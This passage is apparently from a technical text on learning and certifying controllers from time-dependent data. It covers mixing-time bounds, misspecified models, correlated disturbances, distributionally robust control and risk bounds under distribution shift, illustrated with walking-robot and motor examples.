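Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extend this argument from linear models to general classes of functions. They bound the excess risk, which is the average squared difference between the predictions of the fitted model and those of the best model in the class, on a fresh run of the same process. Their main theorem has four conditions:

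- The class contains the true function f*, and the noise is a martingale difference sequence.
- The differences f − f* are bounded by a number B, and shrinking such a difference towards zero gives another difference in the set.
- For differences of size r, the mean fourth power along the trajectory is at most C times the mean square raised to the power α, where α lies between 1 and 2. The authors call this hypercontractivity. It limits how far a model's errors can be concentrated in rarely visited states.
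- The dependence is not too strong. A matrix Γ records, for every pair of times, how much knowledge of events up to the earlier time can change the probabilities of events from the later time on. Its norm ‖Γ‖ is 1 for independent data.

The expected excess risk of least squares is then at most

8·E[M_T] + r² + B²·|F_r|·exp(−T·r^(4−2α) / (8C‖Γ‖²)).

M_T measures how closely functions in the class can fit pure noise. If extreme noise values are sufficiently rare, the standard bound on M_T does not contain Γ and matches the rate for T independent samples. |F_r| is the number of functions needed to approximate all differences of size r. Dependence enters only through the last term, which shrinks exponentially when α = 2. Boundedness alone guarantees only α = 1, in which case the exponent contains T·r². Then r² must be at least of order ‖Γ‖²/T, so dependence also affects the main term.

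The burn-in can be extremely long. With α = 2, C = 3, B = 1, r² = 1/T and a ten-parameter class for which ln|F_r| = 10·ln(1/r), the last term falls below r² once T ≥ 144·‖Γ‖²·ln T. If the influence of the past halves every 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, ‖Γ‖² is about 17 million. T must then be at least about 60 billion steps, or 38 years of walking, so an engineer cannot use the theorem to certify a model fitted to this log. Ziemann and Tu do find the predicted trends in simulations of a stable nonlinear system.

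Linear models have much shorter burn-ins. Tu and colleagues cite a result that makes the burn-in proportional to the mixing time multiplied by the input dimension. For a mixing time of 1,000 steps and ten input dimensions, this gives 10,000 steps, apart from a constant factor, and the log is 46 times as long. *Joint Identification of Linear Dynamics and Noise Covariance via Distributional Estimation* (2026) proves that the error in a stable linear system's estimated matrix shrinks with the inverse square root of the length of a single run. *Finite-sample bounds for multi-output system identification* (2026) treats models that may be nonlinear in the state but are linear in their unknown parameters. It bounds the one-step prediction error at all states, inputs and times simultaneously, so the engineer can keep updating the model without losing the stated confidence. Both 2026 results assume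 that the model class contains the real system.

### Systems that never mix

In some systems, the effect of the starting state never fades. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives periodic walking gaits as an example. If a robot walks with a perfectly regular step, its position in the step cycle always depends on where in the cycle it started. The mixing time is therefore infinite, and a burn-in that grows with the mixing time would never end.

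Tu and colleagues avoid mixing conditions by using m independent runs of T steps each. They study linear regression with d-dimensional inputs and require the inputs in a run to vary enough in every direction. If m is at least a constant multiple of d, the worst-case error is proportional to d/(mT), the same rate as for mT independent examples. Unlike in the earlier remedy, every transition contributes to this rate. The runs can be short, and the steps within each run can be strongly dependent.

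With fewer runs than dimensions, the worst-case rate is d²/(m²T), which is worse than d/(mT) by a factor of d/m. With 36 dimensions and nine runs, the factor is four. A simple linear system on the border of instability attains this rate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model's error is averaged over a fresh run as long as the training runs, and longer runs can be harder to predict. Tu and colleagues therefore also analyse examples drawn independently from the distribution at each time step. With these examples the rate is still d/(mT) when there are few runs, so the dependence itself causes part of the loss.

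Shekhtman and colleagues extend the result beyond squared errors to maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Their proof treats each run as one sample, shows that the fitted distribution over whole runs is close to the true one, and then converts this closeness into a bound on the parameter error. A small parameter error changes the distribution of a long run more than that of a short one, which supplies the missing factor T. The squared parameter error falls as 1/(mT) if each run keeps adding information about every parameter. The true distribution must again belong to the model class.

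### When the model class is wrong

Suppose the engineer models a motor's torque as proportional to the command, but the real motor responds slightly nonlinearly. Least squares estimates the best linear approximation, and the residual contains the unexplained curvature as well as noise. Because commands change slowly, a positive residual makes a positive residual at the next step more likely. The residuals are no longer a martingale difference sequence, and the cross terms between different times no longer vanish from the variance.

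The long-run variance includes these pairs. Let v_t be the residual multiplied by the input, with the input scaled to variance 1, and let γ_h be the covariance between v_t and v_{t+h}. The long-run variance is

γ_0 + 2(γ_1 + γ_2 + γ_3 + …),

and the expected excess risk of a model with one coefficient is about this number divided by N, the number of samples. With independent data or martingale noise, only γ_0 remains. If the products v_t tend to alternate in sign, the sum can even be smaller than γ_0, and dependent data are then better than independent data.

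Suppose the command x is a normally distributed series with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring values, and the torque is x + c(x³ − 3x) plus independent noise of variance 1. The best linear model has slope 1 for every c, and the covariances can be calculated exactly.

| Coefficient c | Share of residual variance from the curvature | γ_0 | Long-run variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
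| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 1.11 | 2.47 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.42 | 6.86 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 2.68 | 24.4 | 9.1 |

The ratio is the number of dependent samples needed to match one independent sample. At c = 0.05, the curvature causes only 1.5% of the residual variance, yet the engineer needs more than twice as much data as with independent samples. The ratio rises gradually with the model error and stays below 14 even for very large c.

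Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *The noise level in linear regression with dependent data*, prove that least squares has this behaviour in finite samples. For stationary data with d inputs and one output, the excess risk is, with confidence 1 − β, at most a constant times

σ²(d + ln(1/β)) / N.

Here σ² is the variance of a block's summed products v_t, divided by the block length, in the worst direction of the input space. It approaches the long-run variance as the blocks get longer. The mixing time affects only the burn-in. The number of blocks must exceed a multiple of d + h²·ln(1/β), where h bounds how heavy the tails of the input distribution are, and the mixing error summed over the blocks must stay below a fraction of β. The products v_t must also have enough finite moments. The theorem leaves most of its constants unspecified, so an engineer cannot calculate the burn-in from it.

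The proof still uses blocking, but combines it with Bernstein's inequality, which treats the variance and the largest possible value separately. For N terms of size at most b, in independent blocks of length k, the average exceeds its mean by at most

2·√(v·ln(1/β)/N) + 4bk·ln(1/β)/(3N)

with confidence 1 − β, where v is the variance of a block's sum divided by k. The block length multiplies only the second part, which shrinks faster. With v = 0.1, b = 1, k = 50 and β = 1%, the two parts are 0.0043 and 0.0031 for 100,000 samples. For ten million samples they are 0.00043 and 0.00003. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms, so it would leave the factor k in the main part at every sample size.

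Nagaraj and colleagues proved a lower bound in which the worst-case error grows by a factor of the mixing time when the model class is wrong. Ziemann and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their own result because the lower bound concerns the worst process with a given mixing time, whereas their result concerns the particular process that produced the data. The two results agree when the data are constant within each block, because the long-run variance is then γ_0 times the block length. The copied scenarios of the previous section are an extreme case of this.

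*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to nonlinear models with the square loss. The class must either be convex or contain the true regression function. Its functions must also have small extreme values whenever their typical size is small, a condition similar to hypercontractivity. Finite classes, bounded smooth functions and many classes with finitely many parameters satisfy this condition. With d parameters, the main term is again (d + ln(1/β))/N times a variance of the summed products. Slow mixing lengthens the burn-in.

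The excess risk leaves out the error of the best model. In the example with c = 0.1 and 459,000 samples, the expected excess risk is about 0.000015, while the curvature that no linear model can represent adds 0.06 to the mean squared error, 4,000 times as much. More data reduce only the excess risk. The effect of the curvature error on a controller is discussed under wrong models. The fitted slope may also differ from the physical parameter the engineer wants, as happens when correlated disturbances bias the estimate.

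### Bounds for every model in a class

All these results concern the model that minimizes the squared error or maximizes the likelihood. Engineers who train neural networks rarely know whether they have found that model, and their model classes are usually not convex. A uniform bound covers every model in the class, so it holds however the engineer chose the model.

*Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026) derives such bounds by counting models. A computer that stores p parameters with B bits each can represent at most 2^(Bp) models. Dividing the allowed error probability among them, as with the twenty candidate policies earlier, adds a term Bp·ln 2 to the bound. For dependent data, the paper uses blocking, which gives n/(2a) effective samples for a record of length n and blocks of length a. It also gives a second bound, based on single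 points spaced a steps apart, which doubles the effective sample size to n/a. The second bound's margin becomes smaller when the model fits the data well.

The example is a linear series in which each value equals half the previous one plus noise of variance 1. The model has one 32-bit parameter, and the record contains 200,000 values. The mixing condition requires a spacing of at least 17 steps, which leaves 5,882 blocks or 11,764 spaced points. The average squared error in the data is about 0.98. At 95% confidence, the block bound adds 3.3 to this error, and the spaced-point bound adds 0.63. For least squares on the same series, the martingale calculation gives an expected excess risk of about 1/200,000.

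The margin grows quickly with the size of the model. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and the same spacing, the block bound's margin exceeds the largest possible loss until the record has about 1.5 billion steps, so the bound gives no information before then. At 50 steps per second, 1.5 billion steps is almost a year of data. As with policies, testing the finished network on separate runs avoids the need for such a long record.

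### One long run or many short ones

A single run needs no resets and spends little of its time starting up, but *Learning Linearized Models from Nonlinear Systems under Initialization Constraints with Finite Data* (2025) notes that a single run is risky if the system is unstable, because the state can grow out of control. Using many runs requires repeated restarts, and several existing analyses assume the user can set the starting state to exactly zero, which is difficult on a real robot.

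If the model class is right and the system is stable, it matters little whether the data come from one long run or several shorter ones. *Weak-Form Recovery of Stochastic Generators* (2026) compares a single simulated run with eight pooled runs of the same total length. The results support estimating coefficients from one run when the terms of the equation are known, but do not establish that one run is enough to identify those terms.

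If no model in the class matches the true system, how the engineer collects the data can change which model is best. *Finite-Sample LTI System Identification from a Misspecified Finite Model Set* (Chatzikiriakos and Iannelli, 2026) studies the choice among a finite list of linear models that may not include the true system. It proves that the best candidate is the one with the smallest parameter error when errors are weighted by the average size of the states and inputs in the data.

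Suppose the true system is x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t + w_t, where the inputs and the noise are independent with variance 1. Candidate A has coefficients 0.8 and 1, so its state coefficient is off by 0.1. Candidate B has coefficients 0.9 and 1.2, so its input coefficient is off by 0.2. Each candidate's error is the square of its coefficient error times the mean square of the state or input it multiplies. In a long run, the mean square of the state is 10.5, so the error is 0.105 for A and 0.04 for B, and B is better. In runs of five steps from rest, the mean square of the state is only 3.3. The error of A falls to 0.033 while that of B stays at 0.04, so A is better. Collecting more data of either kind makes the choice more certain but doesn't change it. The engineer should therefore use runs that resemble the intended use in length, starting states and inputs.

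Many runs also make it easier to measure the fitted model's uncertainty, because the engineer can resample whole runs and refit the model each time. The spread of the results then includes all dependence within a run. With a single run, the engineer has to estimate the long-run variance from the residuals. *An efficient stochastic generalized method of moments estimator for nonlinear moment models* (2026) does this with Bartlett weights, which multiply the covariance at lag h by 1 − h/(L + 1) and ignore lags beyond L. In the motor example with c = 0.1, the true value is 6.86, but even with exactly known covariances, L = 10 gives 3.8 and L = 100 gives 6.4. Too small an L makes the model look more accurate than it is.

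For the walking robot, 459 runs of 20 seconds contain as many transitions as the long walk. They outnumber the robot's state dimensions, need no mixing time, and can each start on different ground. If that many resets are impractical, a few dozen longer runs are still better than one, because a single walk may never reach the rare kind of ground where the model is worst.

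## When disturbances are correlated over time

A simulator of a control system has to produce a disturbance at every time step, such as a push of wind, a customer's order or a change in load. The usual code draws a new random number each time, from the same distribution and independently of all earlier draws. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, write such systems as

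X(t+1) = f(X(t), A(t), W(t)),

where X is the state, A the action and W the disturbance. They note that theory traditionally treats the disturbances as i.i.d. This keeps the mathematics simple, because the past then contains no information about the future beyond the present state. A shop with independent demand, for example, can use a base-stock policy, which means ordering up to a target level in each period. As Shapiro and Xin (2017), in *Time inconsistency of optimal policies of distributionally robust inventory models*, point out, the policy computed at the start then remains optimal in all later periods.

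Real disturbances tend to persist. If a gust of wind fades with a half-life of two seconds and the controller runs at 50 steps per second, the correlation between neighbouring steps is 0.993. When a robot picks up a crate, it carries the extra weight for the whole trip. Demand varies with the time of day and the day of the week, and Wang and colleagues cite data from call centres and hospitals in which arrivals depend strongly on both.

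Correlation between disturbances over time is a separate problem from dependence between rollouts. If the walking robot's 459 rollouts are independent, the 1% bound holds in the simulator. But if the simulated pushes change at random from step to step while real pushes last for seconds, the real robot faces scenarios that the simulator almost never produces.

### Equal disturbances with six times the variance

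Consider a closed loop, meaning a system with its controller running, in which

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + w(t).

The disturbance w has mean zero and variance 1. Its correlation is 0.8 from one step to the next, 0.8² over two steps, and so on. Squaring the equation and averaging gives

Var x = 0.81 Var x + 1 + 1.8 C,

where C is the covariance between x(t) and w(t). With independent disturbances C is zero, so Var x = 1/0.19 = 5.3. With correlated ones, x(t) contains the previous disturbance, which resembles the present one. Hence C = 0.8(0.9C + 1), which gives C = 2.86 and Var x = 32.3. The ratio of the two variances is (1 + 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) = 6.1, where 0.72 is the product of 0.9 and 0.8. The disturbances are no larger than before, but successive ones now add up where independent ones would partly cancel.

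An engineer who assumes independence and sets a limit at three standard deviations of x expects Gaussian disturbances to push the state past it 0.27% of the time, but they do so 23% of the time. A test in the same simulator doesn't reveal the mistake. If the limit is at four standard deviations and the engineer checks the state at the end of 459 independent simulated runs, there is a 97% chance that none is past the limit. That result would support a violation probability of at most 1%, but the real loop is past the limit about 11% of the time.

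### Why fitting a model does not help

The engineer might hope to correct the model with real data. But least squares on a record of this loop converges to the covariance of x(t+1) and x(t) divided by the variance of x:

0.9 + C/Var x = 1.7/1.72 = 0.988.

The noise is no longer a martingale difference sequence, because the present state helps to predict it, and the fit attributes the disturbance's persistence to the loop. With a longer record, the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. After 10,000 steps, the textbook 95% interval runs from about 0.985 to 0.991. In the fitted model, a disturbance takes 59 steps to fade by half, but in the real loop it takes seven.

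| Correlation between steps | State variance relative to independent noise | Time beyond the three-sigma limit | Coefficient found by least squares | Residual correlation at one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.27% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 0.932 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 6.5% | 0.966 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 6.1 | 23% | 0.988 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 12.8 | 40% | 0.997 | 0.85 |

The fitted model reproduces the variance of x. Its residuals have a variance of 0.75, and 0.75/(1 − 0.988²) is again 32.3. A comparison of simulated and recorded states therefore looks fine as long as the controller stays the same. Suppose the engineer then adds feedback of −0.488x to reduce the model's coefficient to 0.5. The model predicts a state variance of 1.0, but the true coefficient becomes 0.41 and the true variance 2.4. The state therefore exceeds a three-sigma limit based on the predicted variance about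 5% of the time.

### Checking the residuals for correlation

The standard check uses the residuals, the differences between each measured state and the fitted model's prediction. The engineer computes the correlation between residuals one step apart, two steps apart and so on, and compares each with the band ±2/√N, where N is the number of residuals. If the noise is independent, about 95% of these correlations fall inside the band. For 459 residuals the band is ±0.09, so the example's residual correlation of 0.71 is far outside it.

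The check can also miss a serious fault. Suppose 5% of the disturbance's variance comes from a slow component with a correlation of 0.99 between steps, and the rest is independent. The state variance is then 1.8 times its value under independent noise, and the state exceeds its three-sigma limit 2.6% of the time, ten times as often as expected. Least squares estimates the coefficient as 0.947. This fit absorbs so much of the slow component that no correlation between residuals exceeds 0.02, however many steps apart they are. The engineer would need about 11,000 steps to detect a correlation that small. The usual band is also too wide for the correlation between residuals one step apart. For a first-order model with a coefficient of 0.2, independent noise gives this correlation a standard deviation of 0.2/√N rather than 1/√N, so the band should be five times narrower.

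A richer model can remove the residual correlation without giving the right loop. In the main example, a model with two past states fits perfectly:

x(t+1) = 1.7 x(t) − 0.72 x(t−1) + independent noise.

The numbers 1.7 and 0.72 are the sum and product of 0.9 and 0.8. The same record could therefore come from a loop coefficient of 0.9 and a disturbance correlation of 0.8, or the other way round. With additional feedback of −0.5x, the state variance is 2.3 in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Even an unlimited record of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases, so the engineer has to measure the disturbance directly or add a known random input and observe how the loop responds.

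Disturbances can also depend on each other without being correlated. Suppose the wind alternates between long calm periods and long rough ones, with variances of 0.2 and 1.8, but each push is equally likely to go either way. The correlation is zero at every time lag and the state variance is as expected, yet the state exceeds its three-sigma limit 1.3% of the time. Repeating the correlation check on the squared residuals can reveal this pattern.

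### Modelling the correlation

If the disturbance follows w(t+1) = 0.8w(t) + e(t) with independent e, the engineer can treat w as a second state variable. The remaining noise e is independent, so the usual theory applies. The controller can also use the correlation, because the last disturbance helps predict the next one. For example, a controller that only cancels 0.9x(t) leaves a state variance of 1. If it also subtracts the predicted disturbance, the variance falls to 0.36.

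Subtracting 0.8 times the last disturbance requires an additional assumption about the form of the correlation. If the disturbances are in fact independent, the subtraction raises the variance from 1 to 1.64. *Distributionally Robust Inventory Control When Demand Is a Martingale* assumes less. It fixes only the mean and range of demand and the rule that expected demand tomorrow equals actual demand today, then computes the best policy against the worst demand process that meets these conditions. The policy takes past demand into account, but the guarantee still depends on the rule, which does not hold for a shop where demand returns to normal after a busy day.

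### Replaying whole sequences from the record

An engineer who doesn't want to choose a formula for the disturbances can use recorded ones. Each scenario then contains one unbroken sequence with the same length as a rollout. The test bound only requires the scenarios to be independent of each other, so it holds for any correlation within a sequence.

Using whole wind sequences as scenarios leaves fewer scenarios, because the sequences need gaps between them, as the blocks of a long run do. Adding starting postures to each wind sequence doesn't add samples for a claim about new wind, just as it didn't for new terrain.

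Joining short pieces at random produces more sequences but breaks the correlation wherever two pieces meet. In the example loop, the true state variance is 6.1 times the value for independent disturbances. Pieces of 10 steps give a ratio of 4.4, and pieces of 50 steps give 5.8.

Replay also requires the actual disturbances. Without a wind sensor to measure them, the engineer has to calculate them as x(t+1) minus the model's prediction, so any error in the model also affects the calculated disturbances. With the fitted coefficient of 0.988, replaying these disturbances under the old controller reproduces the record exactly, and the error appears only when the controller changes. The recorded disturbances also don't change in response to a new policy, and they include only the weather that occurred during recording.

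### An adversary that perturbs every step

The third repair is to leave the correlation unspecified and design for the worst case. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an adversary that represents model errors, changes in the environment and hidden factors that make the real dynamics non-Markovian. With correlated disturbances, the loop is non-Markovian if the controller measures only x, because past states then help predict the next one.

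Wang and colleagues formulate this as a game. At each step the controller chooses an action, and the adversary chooses the distribution of the disturbance from an ambiguity set around a nominal distribution. The adversary's choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. After a gust, for example, it can choose a distribution that makes another gust likely, so correlated disturbances are among its possible strategies. The controller maximises its worst-case total reward, in which a reward t steps ahead counts with weight α^t for some α below 1. The best achievable value u satisfies

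u(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + α · min over ψ of E_ψ[u(f(x, a, W))] },

where r is the reward and ψ ranges over the ambiguity set.

In a one-step example, the disturbance can only take values between 0 and 1, and larger values are better for the controller. Nominally it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adversary may move probability mass by a mean squared distance of at most 0.02. The adversary cannot lower the 0, so its best choice is to lower the 1 to 0.8, which reduces the mean from 0.5 to 0.4.

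The equation above applies when the adversary sees the current action before it chooses. Wang and colleagues recommend this version for portfolio management, because a market may react to a large trade. For a workshop that sets its service speed, they prefer an adversary that doesn't see the current action, since customers don't time their arrivals to the current speed. This weaker adversary leads to a less cautious policy, but the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

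Some related methods give the adversary a separate ambiguity set for each time step. Fochesato, Falconi and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust LQG with Kullback-Leibler Ambiguity Sets*, do this for linear systems with quadratic cost and prove that the optimal policy is still linear. With any such method, it is important to check whether the adversary can react to earlier disturbances. If it must choose all the distributions in advance and the draws remain independent, the guarantee does not cover correlated disturbances, however large the sets are.

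**How much data the game needs.** Wang and colleagues assume that f is known and that the engineer estimates the nominal distribution from n samples. For ambiguity sets based on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move, the error in u shrinks as n^(−1/2) at all states simultaneously. They also study sets that limit how much the probabilities of outcomes may change, using a divergence with a parameter k greater than 1. For k of at least 2, the rate is again n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. For smaller k it is n^(−(k−1)/k), so at k = 1.5 halving the error takes eight times as much data, rather than four times. Lower bounds show that no method can achieve better rates. When the adversary doesn't see the action, the results cover finitely many actions.

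The constants are much less favourable than the rates. Suppose α = 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and states, actions and disturbances are one-dimensional, each lying in an interval of length one. With a smoothness constant of 1 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, it takes about 83 million samples for the error bound to fall below 10, the largest possible value of u.

The theorem also requires the n samples to be i.i.d., although the method is meant for disturbances that are not. An engineer with a correlated record has to thin it first. If consecutive values have a correlation of 0.8, keeping every twentieth value reduces the correlation to about 0.01 and leaves 500 samples from 10,000 steps.

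In a 2025 conference talk with the same title, Wang, Meng and colleagues presented a learning algorithm for the version in which the adversary sees the action. They applied it to inventory control and described the policy in their slides as robust to autocorrelation in demand. This supports the idea behind the method, but the reward in inventory control is an average over time, and a good average does not limit how often a robot falls.

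The example loop shows how pessimistic the game can become. After a disturbance of 1.96, which |w| exceeds in 5% of steps, the next disturbance has mean 1.57 and standard deviation 0.6. To include this distribution, a set around the nominal one needs a radius of 1.62, measured as a root-mean-square distance. But an adversary with that radius can shift the disturbance by 1.62 in the same direction at every step, and the loop then settles at an average displacement of 16. The real loop's displacement has a standard deviation of 5.7 and is 16 or more only 0.4% of the time.

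A single budget for the whole disturbance sequence is less conservative. Turning a long independent sequence into the correlated one takes a root-mean-square movement of 0.69 per step, and a constant push of that size displaces the loop by only 6.9. But over a finite horizon, the optimization problem grows with the number of steps, so longer horizons take more computation. *Infinite-Horizon Distributionally Robust Regret-Optimal Control* avoids this growth by treating the infinite horizon directly.

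### Robust optimization from Markov data

The methods so far either assume independent samples or reduce the record to a few nearly independent ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (Li, Sutter and Kuhn, 2021) uses every step of a single correlated record. The samples come from a Markov chain with d states, each reachable from every other, and the aim is to choose one decision with a low long-run average loss.

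The method counts how often each state follows each other state. Its prediction is the highest average loss under any Markov chain whose transition probabilities are within a distance r of the observed ones. The distance is the conditional relative entropy, which compares the observed and candidate transition probabilities out of each state and weights the result by how often the record visits that state. For independent data, it reduces to the ordinary relative entropy between distributions.

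Li and colleagues show that the probability of a disappointment, where the true average loss is higher than predicted, falls at least as fast as e^(−rT) in the long run, where T is the length of the record. This also holds for the decision the method selects. Among all methods whose disappointment probability falls at this rate, none has a lower true loss. If r shrinks to zero as T grows but stays at or above d/T, the prediction converges to the true loss.

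For example, a wind record might have 1,000 steps, half calm and half gusty, with the weather changing after 5% of the steps of each kind. Setting e^(−rT) to 1% gives r = 0.0046. The worst chain within this distance has gusts 70% of the time. A method for independent data, using ordinary relative entropy and the same r, would allow gusts only 55% of the time. Because the weather is persistent, the observed share of gusts has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so the five-point margin is too small in roughly one record out of four.

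Li and colleagues tested the method on a retailer who chooses which brands to offer while customers switch between brands. On simulated data with ten brands, and on purchase histories of 2,000 real customers, its true loss was lower on average and varied less than that of two methods designed for independent data. A Wasserstein method for Markov chains did worse on short records but about equally well with 300 or more samples.

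The guarantee is weaker than a certificate in some respects. The e^(−rT) rate is asymptotic, so r = 0.0046 does not ensure a disappointment probability of at most 1% after 1,000 steps. Li and colleagues also leave the best choice of r open. Finding the worst chain is a non-convex problem, and their algorithm is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point, where small changes bring no further improvement. The loss there may be lower than the true worst case.

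For a fixed policy, an engineer could divide the joint values of state and disturbance into d cells, assign a loss of 1 to every cell beyond the limit, and use the method to bound the long-run share of time spent in those cells. But the sequence of cells would be only approximately a Markov chain, and a coarse grid can lose some of the correlation. Changing the policy also changes the transition probabilities, so a bound computed from data collected under the old policy does not apply to the new one.

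## When deployment conditions follow a different distribution

The walking robot's 459 rollouts without a violation bound its violation probability at 1%, but only for scenarios drawn from the engineer's sampling distribution. Steep slopes or heavy loads may be more common at a real site than in the simulator, even if the simulator reproduces each of them correctly. An engineer who knows the deployment distribution should draw new scenarios from it and repeat the test. More often, the engineer can only state a limit on how far the deployment distribution may differ from the sampling distribution. The engineer can use that limit to correct the certificate, and the size of the correction depends heavily on how the difference is measured. Simulator errors and shifts caused by a new policy's own behaviour need separate treatment.

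### Multiplying the risk by a likelihood ratio

Suppose no event is more than M times as probable in deployment as in sampling. Failure of the policy is one such event, so

V_deployment ≤ M · V_sampling.

With M = 2, the robot's bound of 1% becomes 2%. To get back to 1%, the engineer has to show a violation probability of at most 0.5% under the sampling distribution, which takes 919 rollouts without a violation. The confidence parameter β stays the same because it concerns the draw of the test scenarios, which still come from the sampling distribution.

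| Likelihood-ratio bound M | Bound in deployment from 459 clean rollouts | Clean rollouts needed for 1% in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 459 |
| 2 | 2% | 919 |
| 5 | 5% | 2,301 |
| 10 | 10% | 4,603 |
| 100 | no information | 46,050 |

Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, call the stricter level ε/M a perturbed risk level. They prove that engineers can also use it for policies designed from samples by replacing ε with ε/M in the design bound. For ten decision variables and M = 2, this raises the number of scenarios the exact bound requires from 1,874 to about 3,750.

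For a continuous quantity, M is the largest ratio of the deployment density to the test density. If the engineer drew slopes uniformly between 0 and 10 degrees and the site's slopes are uniform between 5 and 10, the density doubles and M = 2. If the site's slopes are uniform between 9.9 and 10 degrees, M = 100 and the corrected bound is 100%. That is the right answer for a robot that falls only above 9.9 degrees. If the robot's falls don't depend on slope, the shift doesn't change how often it falls, but the engineer can't tell from the test which kind of robot it is.

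M has to bound the likelihood ratio for the whole scenario, and the ratios of independent factors multiply. Five factors with a ratio of 2 each give M = 32. If the simulator draws a separate push at each of the 1,000 steps in a rollout, a ratio of only 1.01 per push gives M = 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore most useful for shifts in a few factors that the simulator draws once per rollout, such as payload or ground.

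The engineer can keep M small by choosing the sampling distribution with the shift in mind. Suppose the robot may work in a forest or a quarry, and the engineer can describe both. If a coin toss decides which description each scenario is drawn from, M is 2 for either site and at most 2 for any mixture of them. The 919 clean rollouts then certify the 1% bound at both sites. Testing each site separately would take 459 rollouts per site, or 918 in total.

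For normal distributions, Heinlein and colleagues derive M in closed form. In one dimension, with mean m and standard deviation s in deployment and m₀ and s₀ in sampling,

M = (s₀/s) · exp[(m − m₀)² / (2(s₀² − s²))].

When the means differ, M is finite only if the sampling distribution is wider than the deployment distribution. With s₀ = 1.5, s = 1 and means that differ by 0.5, M is 1.66. If both standard deviations are 1, no finite M exists however close the means are, because the density ratio grows without bound in one tail.

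### Other measures at low risk levels

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most τ, then

V_deployment ≤ V_sampling + τ.

With τ = 0.02, the robot's 1% bound becomes 3%, and no amount of testing can bring it below 2%. A shift within this limit can move 2% of the probability onto conditions where the policy always fails, even if those conditions almost never occur in sampling.

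Two other common measures fall between these cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over deployment conditions. If it is at most B, a failure probability p in sampling can rise to the largest q for which

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ B.

For the chi-squared distance, the condition is (q − p)² ≤ B · p(1 − p).

Heinlein and colleagues compared these measures on the same set of 25 normal distributions, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each measure, they searched for the sampling distribution that could include all 25 within the smallest limit. They then calculated how low the risk must be under that sampling distribution to guarantee a risk of at most 1% under all 25. The last column below follows from the test bound.

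| Measure | Limit needed to include all 25 | Level to show in sampling for 1% in deployment | Clean rollouts at β = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 2.05 | 0.49% | about 940 |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 0.03% | about 17,500 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.19 | 0 | no practical number |
| Hellinger | 0.23 | 0 | none |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0 | none |

The zero for KL is rounded. Solving the inequality above for q = 1% and B = 0.19 gives p of about 2 in 100 billion. In this comparison, the likelihood ratio needs the least correction for every target risk below 40%. Above 40%, the other measures need less correction, but few controllers are allowed to fail that often.

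A total variation bound of 0.24 allows shifts that a likelihood ratio bound of 2.05 rules out, so an engineer who wants the advantage of the ratio bound must be able to justify it, particularly in the tails. In the comparison, the best sampling distribution for the likelihood ratio had a standard deviation of 2.03, just above that of the widest of the 25 distributions. A normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 2 lies within the same ranges, but would need an M of more than 100 under that sampling distribution. Sampling with mean 0 and a slightly larger standard deviation of 2.15 covers every combination in the ranges with an M of about 2.5.

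Heinlein and colleagues also tried the correction on randomized predictive control, in which the controller plans a few steps ahead and its plan must respect all limits under every sampled disturbance. Their controller planned two steps ahead for a system with a position and a speed, using 1,000 disturbances drawn uniformly from a square. The actual disturbances came only from four smaller squares at its corners, which together cover a quarter of its area, so M = 4.

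With two decision variables, the expected violation probability is at most 2/1,001, or 0.2%, for disturbances from the full square. The correction raises this to about 0.8%. The test repeated the design 800 times and ran each plan on 40,000 trajectories. The observed violation probabilities were only slightly lower than the corrected bound, both on average and across their distribution. The bound is nearly exact here because the extreme disturbances are the ones that break the limits, and their density actually is four times as high. The disturbance stays constant over the two steps; if it were redrawn at each step, M would be 16 instead of 4.

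### Enlarging each scenario

A likelihood ratio ignores how close deployment conditions are to the sampled ones. If all sampled payloads are below 5 kg and the site has one of 5.01 kg, M is infinite, although a robot that carries 5 kg can probably carry 10 grams more. The Wasserstein distance accounts for closeness because it measures how far conditions move. The correction then requires a stricter test, in which the policy passes a scenario only if it would also pass every condition within a distance r of it.

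Let the test show that a newly drawn scenario fails this stricter requirement with probability at most ε. Suppose the Wasserstein distance between sampling and deployment is at most μ. We can then pair each deployment condition with a sampled one so that the average distance within pairs is at most μ. If the policy fails in a deployment condition, one of two things must be true:

- The paired scenario lies within r, so it fails the stricter test. This has probability at most ε.
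- The paired scenario is more than r away. Since the average distance is at most μ, this has probability at most μ/r, by Markov's inequality.

The violation probability in deployment is therefore at most

ε + μ/r.

For the robot, let the distance be the difference in payload, with r = 0.5 kg and μ = 0.02 kg. The added risk is 0.02/0.5, or four percentage points, so 459 clean rollouts of the stricter test support a bound of 5%. An average change of 20 grams could mean that every load is 20 grams heavier, which is harmless here, or that 4% of the loads are just over half a kilogram heavier and the rest are unchanged. Both changes give the same distance, so the bound has to allow for the second case.

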